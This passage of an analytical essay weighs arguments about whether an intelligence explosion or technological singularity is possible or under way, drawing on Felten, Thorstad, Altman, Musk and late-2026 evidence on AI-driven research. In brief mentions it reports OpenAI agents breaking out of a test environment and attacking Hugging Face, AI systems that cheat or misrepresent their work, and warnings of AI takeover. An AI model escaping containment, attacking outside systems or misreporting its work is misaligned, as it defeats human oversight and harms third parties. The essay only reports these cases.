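If design works like this, Good's feedback loop exists but hardly speeds anything up. Felten said that nobody can know whether design works this way, but he found it very plausible, given what computer scientists know about how little extra computing helps with some problems. He concluded that people who expect an explosion have the burden of proof, which is a fair answer to Good's "unquestionably". The estimates of returns to software research are more direct evidence than chess, though, because they concern AI research itself, and most of their central values are slightly above the level at which the loop accelerates.

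Even the logarithmic rule allows a fast takeoff. If the machine gained its first point in an hour instead of a year, it would go from 10 to 1,000 in 395 hours, or about sixteen days.

### Christiano's reply

In a comment under Felten's first post for Princeton CITP, Christiano disagreed that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He argued that nearly every measure of human output has done so over the long run. He wrote that population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years.

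Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever and expected progress to slow even before it reached fundamental limits. To him, the question was whether technology had already hit its limits or still had room to reach growth of 10 or 100 percent a year. He thought most people would call a large enough increase a singularity.

His reply refutes Felten's generalization, but it doesn't show that growth rates will rise again. The population growth rate has fallen since about 1970, and his figures come from a world in which people did all the research. The reply does establish that ruling out infinite growth doesn't rule out growth much faster than today's. Ruling that out would require evidence about how near the limits are.

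### Why Chalmers kept the name

Chalmers describes a version of Yudkowsky's 1996 series in which intelligence rises as well as speed. Each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, so speed and intelligence both become infinite within four years. He says this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'", but he accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics forbid it, and that finite energy would forbid it in a classical universe.

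He keeps the word "singularity" because speed and intelligence might still rise to the limits of what is physically possible, and human brains are unlikely to be close to those limits. The result would resemble a mathematical singularity closely enough that the name is "not altogether inappropriate". He also separates a strict sense of the term, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from the core sense he uses, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The impossibility of infinite growth is therefore no objection to a singularity in the core sense.

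A ceiling would hardly change the timing of this process, but a minimum time for each generation could stretch it over decades. Both limits rule out infinite growth, so the claim that "physics forbids a singularity" is compatible with either takeoff.

### Infinity as a sign of a change of regime

A model that predicts infinity is wrong on that point but may still be informative. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a literal singularity to population, world output and stock market indices. They had applied similar mathematics to materials that crack under stress. They regard singularities as idealizations that never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". In a real system, friction and finite size keep the peak finite. Sandberg defends hyperbolic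 models on similar grounds.

Their best fits with a simple curve put the singularity in population at 2078 and those in two American stock indices at about 2067. After adding oscillations to the curve, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had already peaked in 1970, at 2.1 percent a year, and they concluded that the world might have entered the transition about eighty years before the calculated date.

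They give an example in which the quantity itself never becomes infinite. If

p = e(1 − C√(T − t))

where C is a constant and e is about 2.718, then p rises to e at date T and no further. Only its rate of growth becomes infinite. So "nothing becomes infinite" can be true of the thing people are measuring and false of its speed.

On this reading, we may still learn something about the future from a model with an impossible ending. But this doesn't support a fast takeoff, because growth may be slower in the new regime than in the old one. Population growth, for example, slowed after 1970.

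### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a fast takeoff without relying on the impossibility of infinite growth. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

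Thorstad thinks ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count as a singularity. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. He contrasts this with a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This strict definition is reasonable for testing a bold claim, but refuting that claim would leave slower singularities possible. Thorstad also grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

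He gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such growth would be extraordinary, so people should think it improbable until they have very strong evidence. This puts the burden of proof on those who predict such growth, but it is not evidence about AI.

Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more on research. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves become harder, no matter who works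 on them.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time disappeared and the rest could not shrink, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Mines, chip factories and power stations also take time to build. His fourth reason is that physical limits eventually slow every kind of growth. More transistors on a chip need more energy and produce more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

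Thorstad's last reason extends Felten's point beyond chess. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have been 33 million times as intelligent in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

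The table separates two claims that these reasons might count against. The middle column covers whether machines will ever become smarter than people, because the threshold definition itself can't be false.

| Reason for doubt | Against smarter-than-human machines | Against a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need strong evidence | No, since Thorstad directs it at growth rates | Yes, until someone supplies the evidence |
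| Ideas get harder to find | Suggests delay | Yes, if difficulty rises faster than research effort |
| Bottlenecks | Suggest delay | Yes, if they take effect before superintelligence |
| Physical limits | Only if the ceiling is near human level | Only if they take effect before superintelligence |
| Intelligence lags behind computing | Suggests delay | Yes, unless computing speeds up enough to compensate |

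Chess shows why most entries in the middle column are only delays. Chess programs improved linearly while their inputs grew exponentially, which is the pattern Thorstad describes, yet they overtook every human player.

Thorstad also argues that the best-known defenses of the hypothesis do not answer these doubts. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

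Thorstad's most specific objection to Bostrom concerns a model in which design effort is proportional to a machine's intelligence I and recalcitrance is 1/I. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives I′ = I², so growth is hyperbolic. With constant recalcitrance, it would be only exponential. Bostrom supports the 1/I assumption by supposing that machines doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence. He accepts several of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as training a machine on the entire Library of Congress, as plausible improvements, but sees no reason why they would together produce a sustained explosion.

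### Replies to Thorstad

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condenses Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers disputed the paper and Thorstad replied. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slow but hyperbolic one. Sevilla wrote that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get much harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers.

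Thorstad's figures for chips illustrate Sevilla's point. Moore's law produced 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in research productivity means each doubling took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI systems running on those chips did all the research, each doubling of computing power would also double the number of researchers. That is much more than the 14 percent increase needed, so progress would accelerate. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work and that chip production never delays them. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection than the falling productivity of research.

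Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of five reasons, and that he had found no argument strong enough to outweigh all five. He also said that his paper concerned a technological singularity, while Sevilla's models concerned an economic one. Matthew Barnett, another reader, doubted that the two could be separated so easily, since economists think new technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

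Sevilla had added that under weaker assumptions, growth might still be up to ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. Thorstad answered that a jump to a higher constant rate is accelerated growth, whereas the hypothesis he rejects requires growth that keeps accelerating. The distinction is correct, but it makes that hypothesis narrower than many readers would expect. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, which takes about 26 percent growth a year. A sudden jump to a constant 26 percent would count as a singularity under Cotton-Barratt's definition but not under Thorstad's.

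Thorstad also called it "deeply misleading" to say that economic growth had accelerated for most of human history, because the fastest sustained growth ever seen was exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed, writing that a shift over time from slower modes of growth to faster ones sounds very much like acceleration. They disagree partly about whether growth has followed a few exponential modes, as Hanson thinks, or one continuous curve.

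Other replies concerned bottlenecks. A reader called calebp argued that AI developers can often get around a shortage of one input by using more of another, for example by using computing power to generate training data. RobertM pointed out that bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. He also asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an explosion already under way. The chess example shows that people can overcome bottlenecks eventually, which supports the threshold claim more than it supports a fast takeoff. His question about evidence is harder to dismiss, because a demand for extraordinary evidence is useful only if something could meet it before an explosion begins. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research could provide that evidence.

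### Inferring a fast takeoff from a hyperbolic curve

Conversely, a hyperbolic curve does not by itself show that a fast takeoff is coming. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* gives a simplified version of von Foerster's population formula. The first doubling takes a thousand years from the year 1 and each later one takes half as long, so the population becomes infinite around the year 2000. The curve is hyperbolic from the start, but nobody living in the year 1000 would have noticed a takeoff.

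On a curve of the form 1/(T − t), the next doubling always takes half the time that remains before T. A process that leaves the curve eighty years before T never doubles faster than once in forty years. If it leaves a week before T, its doubling time falls to three and a half days. Every real process must leave the curve at some point, and the shape of its past growth doesn't show when. People who dismiss a fast takeoff because infinite growth is impossible assume that growth will leave the curve early, while people who infer a fast takeoff from a hyperbola assume that growth will follow it until nearly the end.

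The reason for past growth also matters. Ord's condition for a literal singularity is that each round of the loop takes less time than the last, with the time approaching zero. A good fit to centuries of population data is no evidence that a chip factory or a training run could meet that condition.

### The choice of scale

Both errors depend on how people measure intelligence. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten answered readers who said that a straight line in Elo ratings represents exponential improvement. He described "ExpElo", which raises a constant to the power of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts results from the ratio of two players' ratings, while Elo uses the difference, and the predictions are identical. The same method can turn any steadily rising measure into an exponential one, and taking logarithms reverses the change.

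Suppose the constant is chosen so that the ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings equals the odds between them. Thirty years of progress at 50 Elo points a year then becomes a 5,600-fold improvement, doubling about every 2.4 years. The programs and their results are the same on both scales, so we can't tell from the straight line in Elo or the exponential in ExpElo alone whether chess had an intelligence explosion.

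Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the United States Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to rank chess players by Elo, but it doesn't show that a 200-point gain adds the same amount of intelligence, or of ability to design a better program, at every level. A reader, Sami Liedes, argued that only the ranking of players is real and any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but thought other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels. He discussed such error rates in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*.

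The logarithmic rule in his second post has the same weakness. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a machine that scores 1 would never improve, but the same machine measured in units a tenth as large would score 10 and improve. The rule makes a definite prediction only after someone has chosen a unit and explained why design ability depends on intelligence measured in that unit. Thorstad's definition also needs a scale, since "accelerating growth" and "orders of magnitude" have no fixed meaning without one.

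Rescaling a measure of capability can turn a straight line into a hyperbola, but it doesn't change the time between two events, such as the thirty years chess programs took to go from beating an amateur to beating the world champion. How fast progress looks still depends on which events are chosen. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours, but Felten estimated that it was only about 100 Elo points better than its strongest predecessor, or two years of progress at the usual rate.

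## Can a singularity be gradual, and has one begun?

A singularity can be gradual under some definitions. The threshold definition allows it, because machines could overtake people at one intellectual task after another over thirty years. The inflexion point of an S-curve can also come after centuries of slow change. Wood's definition excludes a gradual singularity by limiting the change to about a decade, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's excludes one with the words "fairly rapidly". A literal singularity can be gradual only at first, because its doubling time must shrink to zero.

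"Gradual" can mean slow, or it can mean continuous, without jumps. Scott Alexander illustrates the difference on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the face of Mount Everest. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but the face is still too steep to ski safely. Alexander was describing Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. The forecast has no sudden jump, but a student who started a four-year degree at the 20 percent mark would still be in school when AI became able to do every job.

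### Why a slow takeoff still means explosive growth

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is gradual only in that it is continuous. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes him as Hanson's successor as the leading defender of gradual takeoff. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would also be extremely valuable, so people would use it widely and growth would rise before superintelligence arrived. Both sides can agree about what a superintelligence could do. They disagree about whether the weaker systems before it would change the world a great deal, as Christiano expects.

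A hypothetical example shows why the slow takeoff has more growth. Suppose that superintelligence arrives after four years in two worlds, and that output doubles in the fifth year in both. In the fast takeoff, output grows by 3 percent in each of the first four years, so it is only 13 percent higher when superintelligence arrives. In the slow takeoff, it grows by 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent, so it has already doubled by then. After the fifth year, output is about 2.3 times its original level in the fast takeoff and four times in the slow one.

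The explosive growth starts earlier in the slow takeoff only because both worlds get superintelligence at the same time. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could also think superintelligence is fifty years away, and then the growth might start later than in a fast takeoff next year.

The argument depends on whether nearly finished AI is nearly as useful as finished AI. If AI can do nine-tenths of a programmer's work, the programmer might get up to ten times as much done, which supports Christiano. But a self-driving car saves hardly any labor while it still needs an alert person behind the wheel. If most work resembles driving, the economy could change little until shortly before AI replaced people altogether.

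Christiano now expects the change soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that by November 2026 he was predicting very rapid progress, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause. These warnings are compatible with a continuous takeoff, but they make it less clear that it would meet his test for a slow one, which requires output to double over four years before it doubles in one.

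### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known case for a gradual singularity is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each new wonder soon becoming routine. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, even though intelligence and energy would be extremely abundant.

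Altman never defines "singularity" in the essay, but most of it concerns accelerating change and self-improving technology. He says existing AI tools help researchers build better ones, and he calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because the AI does not rewrite its own code autonomously. He also describes two other loops: revenue from AI pays for more computers, and robots may eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centers.

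Altman's claim is true but uninformative under Sandberg's "self-improving technology" meaning, since people have always used tools to make better tools. It was false under the threshold definition by his own account, because he wrote that humanity was "close to building" superintelligence. It also fails under the strong prediction horizon definition. Altman forecast systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and nobody beyond a true prediction horizon could justify such forecasts.

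He probably meant "event horizon" as a point of no return. In physics, a traveler falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing its horizon, which fits the idea of a singularity that starts while daily life seems normal. But the analogy also makes the claim hard to check, because nothing observable has to happen at the crossing.

Altman also wrote that technological progress looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, although it is "one smooth curve". An exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so its shape can't show that the takeoff started in 2025 or any other year.

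In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that if a singularity can begin while people stay in control and life seems normal, each new ability could count as another sign that it has arrived. With a definition that loose, we can't tell whether the singularity has begun or AI is merely improving.

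### Musk's claims

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the same claim six months before Altman's podcast. According to LaPresse (2026), he said on the *Moonshots* podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon because there is no way back. He argued that AI was growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data. But exponential growth can't be enough, or Moore's law would have started a singularity in the 1960s.

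LaPresse reports that Musk's description of the singularity also included AI surpassing human intelligence. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would come "no later than next year". The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) treats that future moment as the singularity. Musk's Davos forecast therefore contradicts his claim that the singularity had already begun, if we use the threshold definition.

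Musk's later statements use other standards. Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Conversation between AI agents would not by itself satisfy any of Sandberg's nine meanings. In July, Musk wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." But pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s, and being superhuman at "many things" falls far short of being superhuman at nearly every intellectual task.

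Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, would arrive by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). This is a good reason to discount his forecasts, but it matters less for a claim about the present, which people can check directly.

Other leaders have been more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, a standard that AI may already meet, but adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub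 Pachocki, wrote in September that it would not be long before AI could improve itself without human intervention. He was still placing this in the future about six weeks after Altman had said the singularity was here.

### Critics of the claims

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus checks Altman's and Musk's claims against several definitions and finds that none is met. He argues that people can still shut AI down, have not merged with it through brain implants and can still make forecasts. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet about what AGI should be able to do and, by his count, AI could do at most two. This is reasonable evidence about the threshold definition, although Marcus chose the tasks with someone who disagreed with him about AI, and other tasks might give a different result.

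He also mentions companies that cut staff because of AI and later rehired people. That suggests AI was less useful to those companies than they had expected, but it isn't evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research.

Loss of control is another standard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI stopped them. Most definitions of the singularity don't require a loss of control, so whether the attack counts as one doesn't settle whether Altman's claim is right.

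An article from the University of Sydney objects to the idea that AI could "surpass" people. It argues that human intelligence depends on having a living body with needs, so human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on one scale. If that is right, a single date for the threshold makes little sense. But we can still compare results on particular tasks, such as chip design or chess, even though the machine has no body. The objection is therefore stronger against a single scale of intelligence than against the claim that AI could outperform people at most intellectual work.

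### What would count as evidence

The table lists what evidence would show that each definition had been met, and where each definition stood in late 2026. It also includes an economic singularity, in which AI keeps making output grow faster.

| Definition | Evidence that would show it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Doubling times shrink on a consistent measure | Faster since 2024, with no clear further acceleration |
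| Self-improving technology | AI does useful work on its successors | Met |
| Intelligence explosion | AI makes AI progress keep speeding up | Not shown |
| Threshold definition | AI outperforms the best people at nearly every intellectual task | Not met |
| Prediction horizon | Careful forecasts become no better than guesses | Not shown |
| Inflexion point | Growth slows and does not recover | Unknown until afterwards |
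| Physical ceiling | Computing can no longer improve | Not met |
| Infinite progress | No finite measurement could show it | Not shown |
| Economic singularity | Growth in world output rises year after year | Not met |

The phase transition and the complexity disaster are missing because their descriptions don't specify what to measure. Someone could call the spread of AI agents a phase transition today, but another person could reasonably wait to call it one until AI runs most companies.

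### Are doubling times shrinking?

AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, has been doubling faster than before. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

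One increase doesn't establish a continuing trend, and the test is becoming less useful as models improve. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours in a year, which is more than three working weeks. To measure that, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks, so an acceleration could begin without showing up in its data.

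Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such fixed limit on task length. Epoch found that the best score rose faster after April 2024 than before, and in September 2026 it put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. This constant yearly gain would describe the same steady progress as a time horizon that doubles every few months if each 14 points corresponded to the same number of doublings. On either measure, the evidence of acceleration comes mostly from a shift around 2024.

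Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which time horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. They add that people strongly disagree about whether the time horizon trend is faster than exponential relative to "effective compute", which leads to vastly different forecasts.

METR's time horizon could become infinite without an infinite increase in ability. If an AI succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length, its time horizon would have no finite value, even though the AI might still make many mistakes. The graph of time horizons would then have a literal singularity, caused by the way the measure works.

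### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does much of the work of building AI, at least at some companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

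The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. The true effect could be larger if AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, or smaller if people spend much of their time checking its work.

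*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports that METR estimated from inside Anthropic that the company's overall AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI itself is multiplying the pace of research by about 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8 (1.74). Applying the same calculation to METR's range gives a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.4.

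Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not establish an intelligence explosion. At a steady doubled rate, progress that would have taken four years would take two. To establish a feedback loop, researchers would have to show that the speed-up kept growing and rule out extra staff and chips as the cause. METR's estimate comes from one company at one time, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising.

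The AI Futures Project expects this multiplier to rise. Its August update described its favorite method for forecasting automation, which starts with how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts 1, estimates how quickly the result doubles and extends the trend. If the 1.7 figure followed the same rule and the part above 1 doubled every six months, the multiplier would reach 2.4 after six months, 3.8 after a year and 12.2 after two years. But this rapid growth comes from assuming that the part above 1 keeps doubling, which one estimate of 1.7 can't support.

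After METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is possible but puts it somewhat below 50 percent. All of them treat this AI as still to come, and the subtitle of the AI Futures post also places the intelligence explosion in 2027.

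Company leaders have also started to describe self-improvement as under way. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), and that he described researchers and models working together on the next models. This account is secondhand, and I would treat it cautiously. The process he described would count as self-improving technology, but it could continue for years without becoming an explosion.

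### The September 2026 paper

Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Their paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition rules out a gradual intelligence explosion, and a company working at twice its usual pace would fall well short of it.

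They conclude that an intelligence explosion has not started. Productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues for this. METR's caution about the threshold rests on the same calculation, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

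Chan and colleagues expect the main change to come when AI can do all of AI research. If running expert-level systems costs about as much as running today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. If efficiency keeps improving at recent rates, that automated workforce could then grow a hundredfold in months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

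The paper then uses estimates of returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 to calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate after full automation. If nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. That condition is very demanding. The paper says that evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would slow the process, and that direct evidence on processes such as long training runs is lacking.

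A shortage of data could also slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, models can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed, because computers can quickly check the answers. In biology, they might have to wait for the results of experiments.

The paper is more cautious about dates. It says that extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028 are tentative, and recommends taking seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the AI policy research organization GovAI, attributes the expectation of full automation to "some experts".

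People outside the AI companies may not know when an intelligence explosion starts. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the research AI contributes and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, but only the companies have most of those data. The researchers want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Without such reports, outsiders have to judge whether the loop has started largely from figures that companies choose to publish, or from visits such as METR's.

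### Ability and foresight

The threshold definition is easier to test from outside, and AI doesn't yet meet it. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. AI has also found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem, and in some situations it predicts more accurately than they do which research ideas will work. But current systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

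The prediction horizon is harder to test, because a failed forecast may only mean that the forecaster was wrong. Evidence for it would have to show that even well-informed people could no longer forecast better than chance. Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by more than a year between August and November 2026, which shows that progress surprised him, but he and his colleagues still made a new forecast that could prove right. Altman's prediction that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 has held up fairly well so far, if OpenAI is right that its Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

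### Is the economy accelerating?

World output grew by about 3 percent in 2025. Christiano's slow takeoff requires an average of about 19 percent a year for four years, so growth has met neither his test nor any ordinary definition of an economic singularity. Investment has changed much more than output. Chan and colleagues say the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined.

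The economist William Nordhaus proposed other signs in his 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* In his model, if computers can easily replace other inputs, especially labor, then as computing gets cheaper, the share of income that goes to owners of capital should keep rising and productivity growth should accelerate. He found that capital's share had been rising but productivity growth had not been accelerating, and concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

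His data end well before today's AI systems, so his work is now useful mainly for its method. It also shows why no single sign is enough. Capital's share of income can rise because companies gain market power or workers lose bargaining power, even if computers play no part. Faster productivity growth would be better evidence, but it would have to continue for several years before anyone could tell it from an ordinary boom.

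The economy could also react late. Axios points out that even after an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories, companies would have to redesign their work and people would have to decide when to trust the systems. Chan and colleagues add that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, because running experiments, obtaining specialized materials and getting legal approval all take time. Growth of 3 percent is therefore good evidence that no economic singularity has begun, but only weak evidence about the pace of research inside an AI company.
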